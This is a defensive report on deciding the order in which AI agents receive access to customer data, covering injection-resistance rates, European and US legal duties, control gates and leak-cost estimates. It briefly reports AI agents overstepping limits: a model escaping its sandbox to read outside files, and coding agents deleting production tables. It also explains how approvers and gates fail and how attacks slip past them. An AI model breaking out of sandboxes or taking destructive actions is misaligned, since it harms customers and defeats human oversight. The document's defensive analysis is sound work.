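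OpenAI's rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to judge whose models are safer. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for that model. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. It resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, in which the attack is in material the agent reads, so about 2.9% of these succeeded. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a figure of 3.77% and notes that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the shop because its agent reads pasted emails and delivery notes.

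OpenAI and PromptArmor, a security vendor, have both had to make their tests harder. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the results to reveal much, so OpenAI trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to invent stronger attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its tasks resemble real work more closely than many short tests do.

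The shop can use these rates to choose between models and to decide whether to turn on extra protection, since the probes clearly help. But none of the rates is low enough to justify dropping a containment control. In its own injection tests, the shop should assume that an attack will eventually succeed. The tester can give the agent a harmful instruction directly, as if the injection had worked, and check that the database, broker and network stop the agent from carrying it out.

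### When evidence expires

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, when Fable 5.1's results were only ten weeks old. The safeguards changed too. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. If it therefore passes fewer requests to older models, Fable 5.2 may resist injections better than the September figures suggest, but only new tests can confirm this.

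METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks how fast they improve using a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Episode 47 of the research podcast AXRP (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year and almost double during the fourteen weeks that the Agentic Trust Framework requires before its highest level.

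Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If the risk at each tool call is small and constant, a task with 200 calls is nearly ten times as risky as one with 20. A clean record on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely run overnight. Similarly, METR had to build longer test tasks as models improved, because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

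More capable agents may also find gaps that earlier ones missed. During external testing, a model from the Fable 5.1 family exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. When the shop switches models, its firewall rules stay the same, but the new agent may try more ways around them. The shop should therefore repeat its sandbox tests with each new model, including a trial with only invented data in which it tells the agent to look for a way out.

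METR's measure does not show how quickly any particular safeguard weakens. It covers mostly software tasks, and capability and resistance to injection do not always rise together. Without probes, 19.47% of the second Shade's attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, a much lower rate than against the more capable Opus 5. Retesting when the shop's own system changes is more useful than choosing an expiry date from METR's curve.

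| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new safeguards around it | Sandbox, injection tests and a fresh sample of ordinary tasks |
| A new tool or permitted destination | Blocked connections and expired tokens, through that tool |
| A new table, column or kind of customer text | Masking, marker records and access to other customers' rows |
| New staff on duty or a new alert system | An unannounced test of the response time |
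| New backup software or a much larger database | The timed restore |

Some changes are easy to miss because another company makes them. Gray Swan labelled some of its Claude tests "without thinking", meaning with the reasoning mode off, but a change in the default settings of Anthropic's API had turned it on. The error affected results in earlier system cards. The shop can reduce this risk by staying on one model version where the provider allows it, setting important options explicitly, and saving them with each test result.

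Checking a blocked address or an expired token takes seconds, so short tests like these can run every night. Google continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. A small company can keep using the old model while it tests the new one, and transfer the agent's access only after the new one passes. If the provider withdraws the old model before the tests are complete, the agent can go back to masked data until they are.

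## What the law requires before access is given

Giving an agent customers' data can break the law even if a company's safeguards pass every test. In Europe, the company also needs a permitted purpose for the access and must complete some steps before the agent reads any records. The law is much less specific about the order of the technical controls.

The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has no rules specifically for AI agents, but it applies to almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including copying, consulting and storing it. If the online shop is based in Ireland, the GDPR protects all 100,000 of its customers, even those outside the EU, such as Anna Joensen in the Faroe Islands. The shop is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The company that runs the model is normally a "processor",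 which handles data on the controller's behalf.

The agent has no legal role of its own. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats agents as a means of processing data, like any other system. The shop therefore remains responsible for what its agent does with the records.

### A purpose for the copy

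Article 5 of the GDPR contains the basic principles. One is purpose limitation: a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. The shop collected Anna's address to deliver her orders, so it has to check whether giving her row to an agent fits that purpose. If the new purpose differs, and rests on neither the customers' consent nor a specific law, Article 6(4) requires the shop to consider at least these factors:

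- the link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the customers
- the nature of the data, especially whether it includes a specially protected category such as health
- the possible consequences for the customers
- the safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The factors on this list favor an agent that investigates wrong order totals, because customers expect the shop to charge them correctly. They weigh against an agent that estimates which customers would tolerate higher prices, because its link to the original purpose is weak and the result could cost those customers money. A sealed sandbox helps in a borderline case, but it probably wouldn't be enough to justify the pricing project. If the shop does use the data for a new purpose, Article 13 requires it to tell customers first.

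The leading ruling on test copies is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi is a large internet and television provider in Hungary. In April 2018, after a server problem, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the problem but didn't delete the copy.

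In September 2019, an ethical hacker accessed Digi's data on about 322,000 people. The hacker told the company and sent one line from its test database as proof. Digi repaired the flaw, deleted the test database and reported the breach to the Hungarian regulator two days after learning of it. The regulator fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) for breaching purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule against keeping identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires.

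Digi challenged the decision, and a Budapest court referred the case to the EU court. As Halász explains in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the judges held that a company may copy customer data into a test database to run tests and correct errors if that use is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. They saw a specific link between the two purposes in this case, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers had paid for. But the company may not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections take.

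The Budapest court then annulled the finding about purpose limitation but upheld the one about storage limitation. Digi had admitted forgetting about the database. In June 2023, the regulator set a new fine of 80 million forints (about €208,000), which also reflected poor security. The flaw had been known for nine years and could be fixed, and Digi had not properly tested the website or adequately encrypted the data.

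The shop can rely on this ruling when an agent repairs a fault in the order system. Its case is weaker when an agent tries out a new recommendation feature, because no existing service depends on the result. Storage limitation sets no fixed number of days, but the shop may keep a branch only until the task ends, not "in case we need it again". An automatic expiry date is a good way to comply, because people can forget to delete a copy, as happened at Digi.

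### How much data the task needs

Under the data minimisation rule, also in Article 5, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. In a Norwegian case, a regulator applied this rule to a test. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR through a treaty.

While the Norwegian Confederation of Sport was testing a move of its database from a physical server to the cloud, an error left personal data about 3.2 million people, more than half the country's population, exposed on the internet for 87 days. According to GRC World Forums, the data included names, birth dates, addresses, phone numbers and club memberships, and 486,447 of those affected were children aged 3 to 17. The confederation learned of the exposure from the national cyber security centre.

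In May 2021, the Norwegian regulator fined the confederation 1.25 million kroner (about €125,000). According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA* (2021), the regulator found that the confederation had not made the test secure enough and had used more personal data than the test needed. SCC Online adds that the confederation began testing before it had sufficiently assessed the risks.

Under the finding on necessity, the shop should be able to explain why an agent needs each table and column, and why a substitute would not do. The finding concerned the quantity of data, so it is not a general ban on real records in tests. The trial on past bugs described earlier would provide good evidence of whether an agent needs them. If the agent can reproduce most of the bugs with masked data, the shop will struggle to show that similar tasks require the full table.

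Minimisation also applies to each step of a task. In an example from the AEPD, a company checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. An agent that receives only "match" or "no match" when it checks a customer's address follows the same principle.

Regulators learned of both cases through breaches. Other companies probably have similar copies that nobody has investigated, so the small number of fines is weak evidence that regulators tolerate the practice.

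### Duties that come first

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. "By design" means that the shop must build in safeguards both when it chooses how to process the data and during the processing itself. It must therefore design an agent's limits before giving the agent access to the customer table. "By default" means that the system uses only the data necessary for each purpose unless somebody deliberately changes the settings. This covers how much data the system uses, how long the shop keeps it and who can access it.

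A shop can easily breach the second duty if its database service copies every row into each new branch. The duty falls on the shop, so it has to change that setting or make its branches from a masked or reduced database.

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. The company must consider the available technology, the cost, and how likely and how serious the harm to people would be. The article mentions encryption, replacing identifiers with codes, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the safeguards. It does not prescribe sandboxes, egress controls or credential brokers. A company may therefore choose lighter controls for a masked copy than for a full one, but it must be able to justify the choice. Under Article 5, the controller must be able to show that it follows the principles, and dated test results help it do so.

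Article 35 is the clearest example of a requirement that must be met first. The company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. Large-scale use of health data always requires an assessment.

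Using an agent doesn't automatically require an assessment. The AEPD considers agents a new technology but writes that the need for an assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent. A company that already has an assessment for that processing should review it when adding an agent. Under older guidelines from the European regulators, processing that shows two of nine warning signs usually requires an assessment. Giving an agent a full copy of 100,000 customers' records arguably shows two, large scale and new technology. The shop would be sensible to finish an assessment before creating the branch, because it may show that the delivery notes should be left out.

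If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give advice and can extend that by another six. Most companies would rather reduce the risk, for example by masking the table, than wait.

The shop also needs a contract with the model provider before sending it any personal data. Under Article 28, the contract must limit the provider to the shop's documented instructions and require it to protect the data. If the data will leave the EU, the shop also needs an approved legal basis for the transfer. The AEPD advises companies that lack the necessary guarantees to consider redesigning the agent or choosing another type. If the agent involves new recipients, transfers or retention periods, the shop should update the internal record of processing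 activities that Article 30 requires.

### When masked data is still personal

The GDPR usually still applies to a masked table for the company that made it. The shop can connect customer 70356 to Anna with its secret key, or by comparing the orders with those in the original table. So it needs a purpose for the masked copy too, and must limit and eventually delete it. Masking still helps legally because it counts as a safeguard under Articles 6 and 32.

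The position of a model provider that receives only the masked rows is less clear. The EU court considered a similar problem in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

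The SRB collected comments from them and replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. It then sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2023, but the higher court set the annulment aside.

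According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court ruled that a person's opinions necessarily relate to that person, that coded data is not always personal data from the recipient's perspective, and that the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that whether coded data is personal for the recipient depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions, so the ruling matters for private companies too.

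A masked table of order dates and amounts may therefore not be personal data for the shop's model provider, but it could be if the table includes Anna's note about the island's only cello class. Lermen and colleagues found that agents could identify people from masked text for a few dollars each, which makes it harder to argue that a provider could not reasonably do so. Synthetic data also falls outside the GDPR only if nobody can reasonably identify a person from it, and the attacks on unusual records show that leaving out real rows doesn't guarantee this.

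The duty to inform customers applies even if the model provider sees only codes. The shop should therefore list the provider, or at least that kind of company, among the recipients in its privacy notice. This should be one of the first steps, because the notice is due when the customer hands over the data.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would write a version of this approach into the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organisation does. The European regulators opposed this change in a joint opinion in February 2026. The proposal becomes law only when the European Parliament and the Council both adopt it, so companies should plan around the existing definition until then.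 The change would mainly affect the provider, because the shop still has the original table and would have the same duties.

### Health data, state law and card numbers

In the United States, the rules vary by sector and state. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its "minimum necessary" rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the health information needed for the purpose. A clinic must decide which roles need which kinds of information, and may not use an entire medical record without a specific justification. An agent that reschedules appointments would need names, times and contact details, but rarely diagnoses.

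The rule has exceptions, such as disclosures to a doctor for treatment. The clinic also needs a written contract before a model provider handles patient data on its behalf.

HIPAA exempts well-masked data more readily than the GDPR does. HIPAA no longer applies to a copy of patient records once the clinic has removed 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no way to identify a patient from what remains. It also stops applying if an expert finds that the risk of identifying a patient is very small. Under the GDPR, the copy would usually still be personal data for a clinic that kept the original.

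Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and covers processing since April 2026. Companies above certain size limits may collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a product or service the consumer has requested. They may collect, process or share sensitive data, such as health information, only when strictly necessary for what the consumer requested. Agents usually work with data the company already has, so the general limit on collection does little to stop a shop from giving an agent old order records. The sensitive-data rule also covers processing, so it could stop a fitness app from giving an agent its users' health data to test a new feature. The act exempts patient information that HIPAA already protects, so it would not add this limit to a clinic's patient files.

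The most specific rule about test copies is in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Companies that accept payment cards agree to follow it in contracts with their banks and payment firms. Version 4 prohibits live card numbers in test and development systems unless those systems are within the protected card environment and meet all the standard's applicable requirements. An earlier version allowed no exception. A company that breaks the standard risks contractual penalties and could lose the ability to take card payments. Some states also give the standard legal force, as Nevada does for businesses that accept cards.

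Bringing an agent's sandbox up to the full standard is a lot of work, so most companies should remove the card numbers instead. The shop may assume it has none because its payment company stores them, but it should still search its support tickets, where customers sometimes type their card numbers.

### What regulators said about agents in 2026

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is explicitly not guidance. But the report does restate binding duties under the UK GDPR, such as the impact assessment required before high-risk processing, and gives the ICO's early view of how they apply to agents.

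The ICO's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* opposes giving agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The company needs a justifiable reason, and it should not define its purpose so broadly that any task would fit. "Improving the business" would therefore be too broad a purpose for the shop's agent, while "finding the cause of wrong order totals" is specific enough to determine which tables it needs. The ICO also lists connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need as a sign of a poorly implemented system.

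Some of the people the ICO consulted suggested opening more data once an agent had proved that it worked correctly. Others preferred to give it wide access from the start, with controls, because agents perform better with more context. The ICO does not require either approach. But under its reading of minimisation, a company may process only the data it needs for the stated purpose, so better performance alone does not justify access. A good record doesn't change what an agent needs, so the order-totals agent still may not use birth dates after six months without a mistake.

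In its February 2026 guide, the AEPD more directly supports adopting agents in stages. It suggests that companies can start with lower-risk processing and limited cases. It recommends a need-to-know policy that defines which data sources an agent may reach for each kind of processing, and it calls isolated environments essential during test phases. It also warns against accumulating safeguards without evidence that they serve a purpose, which it calls "security theatre". Most of these measures are options companies can choose from, though some describe ways to meet binding duties.

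The Spanish authority, the AEPD, is stricter on one point. It adopts Meta's Rule of Two for agents as a minimum that companies should never go below. For example, it concludes that a company should not let an agent answer email automatically, read messages from anyone and have unrestricted access to sensitive information at the same time.

The shop's support agent resembles that example but has much narrower access, because it can read only one customer's rows and write only to that customer. The guide does not settle whether such limits can replace human supervision. A cautious company would explain in its impact assessment why it considers the limits sufficient, or have a person approve the replies.

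In September 2026, the AEPD announced the first personal data breach reported to it that involved an AI agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent scanned files, logged in, and found weaknesses that let it open invoices and change personal data. An attacker seems to have been using the agent, though the AEPD still had to investigate. The breach is therefore not evidence about companies' own agents.

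AI-assisted attacks affect what counts as adequate security, because Article 32 of the GDPR requires security to match the risk. The president of the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, said that companies must include these attacks in their risk analyses and review how quickly they can respond. A response time that was acceptable two years ago may no longer be enough. The authority also gave familiar advice, such as minimising data and limiting access.

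### What the law leaves to the company

| Source | Status | What must come before access | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5, 6 and 13 | Binding | A lawful, compatible purpose, and information for customers if the purpose is new | Which data the task needs, and when the task ends |
| GDPR, Articles 25 and 32 | Binding | Protective defaults and security suited to the risk | Which controls to use and in what order to build them |
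| GDPR, Article 28 | Binding | A contract with the model provider | Which provider to use |
| GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | Binding if the risk is high | An impact assessment, and consultation if the risk remains high | How to reduce the risk |
| HIPAA | Binding for the organisations it covers | Limits on access by role, and a contract with the provider | What each role needs |
| Maryland's privacy act | Binding above certain size limits | For sensitive data, strict necessity for the requested service | How to limit the data |
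| Payment-card standard | Contractual | Full protection of any test system that holds live card numbers | Whether to protect the system or remove the numbers |
| ICO and AEPD publications on agents | Not binding in themselves | Nothing beyond the duties they explain | Whether to widen access in stages |

None of these rules specifies a number of clean trials, a quota on records or a waiting period between grants. The cyber agencies' guidance recommends more specific controls, but it isn't binding. The rules cover credentials especially poorly. A hosting token is not normally personal data, so the GDPR applies to it only through the records it can open. A token for a system without personal data may fall entirely outside these rules, even if an agent could use it to destroy the company's source code.

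The law also doesn't rank access to copies, credentials and live records. Live access is in one respect the easiest to justify. When the support agent looks up Anna's missing parcel, it uses her data for the purpose she gave it for, while a test copy has to pass the compatibility check. But the support agent also needs the strictest technical controls, so a company that decides the order of access by what is easiest to justify legally could begin with the grant that is hardest to secure.

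## Working out an order for one product

Suppose a vendor sells a coding agent to an electricity supplier with one million customers. The agent will repair the billing software, change the structure of database tables and eventually release new versions. The supplier's developers want it to have six kinds of access: the code with invented test data, a masked sample of 10,000 customers, a credential for the staging environment, individual live records when investigating a reported fault, permission to change production, and a full unmasked copy of the customer database.

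The supplier has checked that it may lawfully use the records for this work and has a contract with the model provider. It still has to decide which grant to make first.

### The dependency table

For each grant, the supplier's engineers write down the controls it needs, a test to pass before the agent gets access, and an event that ends that access.

| Grant | Controls it needs first | Test that opens the gate | Event that closes it |
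|---|---|---|---|
| Code, schema and invented rows | A sandbox in a separate cloud account, with no old keys in it | A search of the sandbox finds no working key, and a connection to the live database fails | Somebody finds a working key in the sandbox |
| Masked sample | The sandbox, a masking rule for every column, a short allowlist, automatic expiry | A search for known names and email addresses finds none, an upload to an allowed site fails, and an expired copy is gone | A column appears without a rule, or a real name appears in the agent's output |
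| Staging credential | The sandbox, a broker, a key that works only in staging | The key fails in production, and the agent's session token fails after it expires | A request with the key arrives from outside the broker |
| One live record at a time | The broker, a session without internet access, row and field limits, a quota, staffed alerts | The agent cannot fetch a second invented customer, and staff respond in time to an unannounced test | Nobody is on duty, or a session hits its quota and nobody can explain why |
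| Production changes | The staging controls, a change log, delayed deletion, separate backups, approval by a person | A timed restore succeeds, staff repair one wrong column without losing later changes, and the approver rejects a planted bad change | A restore fails, or the approver misses a planted change |
| Full copy | The sandbox, a network closed to everything but the copy, automatic expiry, marker records, staffed alerts, a person who reads finished work | Hundreds of different attempts to send data out all fail, and the reader catches a planted marker | An attempt gets through, or a marker turns up outside |

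A new model also starts with every gate closed.

The approver needs testing because people miss a lot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The supplier should therefore show its approver a few finished changes a day instead of every command.

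### Every gate has to pass

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that an action should go ahead only if every mandatory check passes, and that a check nobody has run should count as failed. A readiness score based on such a table would be less strict. A project with five of the six controls for a full copy would score 83%, even if the missing control was the closed network.

Zabolotnii compared this rule with a weighted risk score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent wanted to write a file. With the example weights and threshold, the score allowed 56 of the 63 writes it should have blocked. Tuning the threshold in hindsight removed the difference. But the two rules agree on every case only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At that threshold, any single warning blocks the action, so a good result can no longer make up for a bad one.

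The strict rule has a weakness too. Another vendor's model wrote 124 further cases blind, 79 of which contained a planted failure, and the rule allowed 35 of those 79. Zabolotnii notes that no decision rule can respond to a problem that nothing detects. For example, if the supplier never tests DNS lookups, a leak through DNS will not close any gate.

Records of real incidents are a good source of tests that a supplier may have missed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of agent-related events. In 92 of them the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures from public issue trackers and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary work. By contrast, all 1,054 test cases in the InjecAgent benchmark are attacks. The supplier's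 tests should therefore include routine situations such as a missing configuration file or a half-finished migration.

A team sometimes needs to block an agent's access before anything has gone wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their environments also held credentials for production databases. During normal debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. The tables were temporary and the developers planned to rebuild them, so nobody lost any data and the company did not treat the deletions as incidents. But nothing would have stopped the same command from deleting an important table.

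In such a case, the grant closes when the company discovers that an agent has production access and no approval step. Salomon and colleagues argue that a log with no new incidents is not enough to show that the problem is gone, because the agent can use the same access to run a different command next time. The company has to change the access and then retest every affected configuration.

### From the table to an order

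A grant can open as soon as all its controls have passed their tests. If several grants are ready at once, the supplier first opens the one that exposes the fewest customers. The schedule below applies this rule with four teams. The durations are illustrative, and the dates are the earliest possible.

| Week | Platform team | Security team | Data team | Operations team | Grant that can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
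| 1 | Sandbox | Removal of old keys | Masking rules | Restore, change log, delayed deletion | Code, schema and invented rows |
| 2 | Network rules, expiry | Broker | Masking rules | The same | None |
| 3 | Alerts | Broker | Masking rules | The same | Masked sample |
| 4 | Alerts | Broker | Row and field limits, quota | None | Staging credential |
| 5 | Markers, review of finished work, attempts to send data out | Approval of production changes | Row and field limits, quota | None | One live record at a time, then production changes |
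| 6 | The same | None | None | None | Full copy |

The teams finish 19 weeks of work in six by working in parallel. They can work on masking and the broker at the same time because neither depends on the other, and a delay in masking would not hold up the staging credential. The restore rehearsal doesn't depend on any other task, so it should start on the first day even though no grant needs it until week five. A company with a single engineer would need 19 weeks, but it could still give the agent code and invented rows after two weeks and the masked sample after six.

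The platform team has to test the network twice because the security team doesn't finish the broker until week four, after the first test in week two. The broker is a new destination for the sandbox, so the first test won't cover the whole system by the time the agent receives its first live record.

The coding agent gets access to live records before it gets a full copy. With a quota and staffed alerts, a fault in live access might expose a few hundred customers, while a leak of the full copy could expose a million. The agent looks up one customer in a session without internet access, and it never writes to anyone outside the company. Access to live records is harder to grant to a support agent, which has to answer messages from strangers.

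### Grants in combination

The table has one row for each grant, but an agent's grants can interact. An agent with access to both the masked sample and live records could identify a customer in the sample by matching their unusual pattern of electricity use to the same pattern in a named live record. The supplier can prevent this by opening the two in separate sessions with no shared memory.

Several agents together can also have more access than anybody approved. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is necessary but does not cover this problem, because it considers what each identity can access by itself. Parisel's alternative, least autonomy, also considers the agents it can influence. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. In Parisel's model, only influence above a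 threshold chosen by the company counts. An agent's effective autonomy is then

its own permitted actions + the permitted actions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others

Suppose the supplier has a second agent that uses a production credential to release new code from the repository. The coding agent doesn't have that credential, but it can write to the repository. Each agent could pass a review of its own permissions, yet together those permissions let the coding agent change production in week one. The supplier should have a person approve every release of the coding agent's code until the controls for production changes are ready in week five.

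Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or workflow gates change. The method assumes the worst case, so it will flag some links that are harmless in practice. It also depends on an accurate map of the company's systems, and its distance measure does not distinguish reading a resource from deleting it. Even without the mathematics, a list of who reads what the agent writes would have revealed the problem with the release agent.

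### What a full copy has to earn

The full copy is technically possible in week six, but it may not be worth the risk. A simple estimate of the expected monthly loss from leaks is

p × r × c

where p is the chance of a leak in a month, r is the number of records the leak could reach, and c is the cost per record. The figures here are illustrative. Let c be $10, and suppose that the full copy lets the agent do $15,000 more work a month than the masked sample does. Masked records count at full cost, which makes the sample look riskier than it is.

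| Copy | Records | Expected monthly loss | If p is 1% | If p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000,000 | $10,000,000 × p | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Masked sample | 10,000 | $100,000 × p | $1,000 | $100 |
| Difference | 990,000 | $9,900,000 × p | $99,000 | $9,900 |

The full copy pays only if $9,900,000 × p is less than $15,000, so p must be below about 0.15%, or one leak in 55 years.

A clean record could hardly show that p is so low. By the 3/n rule, the supplier would need about 2,000 deployment-months without a leak, where one deployment-month is one customer company using the product for a month. That would take the supplier alone 165 years. A vendor with 200 similar customers could collect these months in less than a year, but they would not be independent, because a flaw in its agent would affect all 200 customers at once. The model would probably also change during that time,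 and some customers might not notice a leak.

Public incidents cannot supply the missing number either, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry for this.

A company's own test records can also be misleading, because a failure that is very rare per task can still be too common per month. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in its past tests came from 141,006 runs, as McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. If a coding agent failed at that rate and did 100 tasks a month, p would be 0.21%, which is too high. This is only an illustration, because the rate does not carry over to billing software. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

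The case for the full copy therefore has to rest on structural controls, which work whatever the agent does. For the network control, the supplier can estimate the benefit. A large leak requires the agent to send the data and the control to be faulty at that moment. If the two are independent,

p = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries to send the table out in a given month and b is the share of the time that the control is faulty. Suppose a is 5% and the control breaks once a year. If a nightly test finds the fault within a day, b is 1/365 and p is about 0.014%, a tenth of the limit. If the fault lasts 87 days, as the exposure at the Norwegian sports confederation did, b is 24% and p is about 1.2%, eight times the limit.

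The two chances are not fully independent, because an attacker can keep trying until the control breaks, so the supplier should aim well below 0.15%. It also has to count leaks through other routes, such as the model provider and the finished work.

Reducing r is often easier than reducing p. If a copy covering one region's 50,000 customers is good enough for the same work, it contains only 40,000 more records than the sample and is worthwhile at any p below 3.75%.

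### What the formula omits

The cost per record is the least reliable number in the example. Cyentia's *Exaggeration per record* compared a published average with about 15 years of incidents. Even for breaches of the size the average was meant for, an estimate based on it had a 74% chance of being off by at least 100% and a 37% chance of being off by at least a factor of ten.

Published figures for the cost per record vary widely, so the choice of figure changes the result a great deal. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) gives a mean of about $1 per record for large breaches. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) mentions a breach of one million records that cost about $39 million, half of what a standard formula predicted. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* gives IBM's figure of $166 per customer record in breaches that involved unapproved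 AI tools.

| Cost per record | The full copy pays if p is below | Clean deployment-months needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.5% | 200 |
| $10 | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| $39 | 0.04% | 7,700 |
| $166 | 0.009% | 33,000 |

The formula also assumes that a leak of 100 times as many records costs 100 times as much. The 2019 paper cites two studies in which the cost grew more slowly, in proportion to the number of records raised to the power 0.76 in one and 0.3 in the other. At those rates, 100 times as many records would cost about 33 or 4 times as much. But if a leak of the full copy still costs $10 million, the limit on p rises only from 0.15% to at most 0.20%, because the slower growth makes the small leak more expensive.

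An average also does not show the size of the worst case. At p = 0.1%, the full copy costs $10,000 a month on average, but the supplier pays nothing in most months and might one day pay $10 million. A company that could not survive that bill should reject the copy even when the formula favours it.

The formula also leaves out most of the harm to customers, since the company pays only for what regulators, courts and departing customers make it pay for. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) estimates the cost of identity theft after large breaches. Its model attributes 171.8 million victims to the 2009 breach at Heartland, a payment company, and 6.95 million to the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, although Equifax exposed more records. The paper's explanation is that criminals already had so many stolen identities by 2017 that new ones were worth less. The Heartland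 figure is more than half the population of the United States, so these estimates are very rough, but the harm is still more than zero.

The cost test also leaves out deleted and altered data, the cost of the controls, and the time people spend reading the agent's work. A copy that passes the test can still be unlawful.

### The case for opening access sooner

Companies that sell copies of production databases make a good case for real data. An employee of Upsun, a hosting company, describes a staff account, "user_7", that has been through years of schema changes, feature switches and odd cases in the billing logic. It triggers bugs that nobody can reproduce with a new test account. The employee argues that invented data could not recreate that history, and that performance tests on a table of 50 rows don't show how the real system performs. Dascalescu, in *Introducing the Xata MCP server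 2.0*, adds that a copy has the same gaps and skew as the real data, so an agent can check whether a column holds values that would break a rule before writing that rule.

Much of this work can be done without unmasked records. A masked copy of the whole table is usually good enough for performance tests. To find out whether a planned rule would fail, somebody can run one query on the live database and tell the agent how many records break the rule. Investigating the user_7 bug takes the records of one account, whose owner works for the company and can agree to the test.

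Masked data won't reproduce every bug, because masking can remove the values that trigger some of them, as Upsun itself acknowledges. For example, a monthly billing run across a million accounts might fail only with the real values. If nobody can tell which accounts cause the failure, the supplier can't pick out a few rows and needs the full copy, but only for that task and only until it is done.

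Delaying access also means going without the work an agent could do. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. It argues that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while companies give up more by not using agents as they take on work that once needed a person or a team. According to Anthropic, companies that let Claude Code run with an automatic check instead of permission prompts ship about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose this setting may have been more productive anyway.

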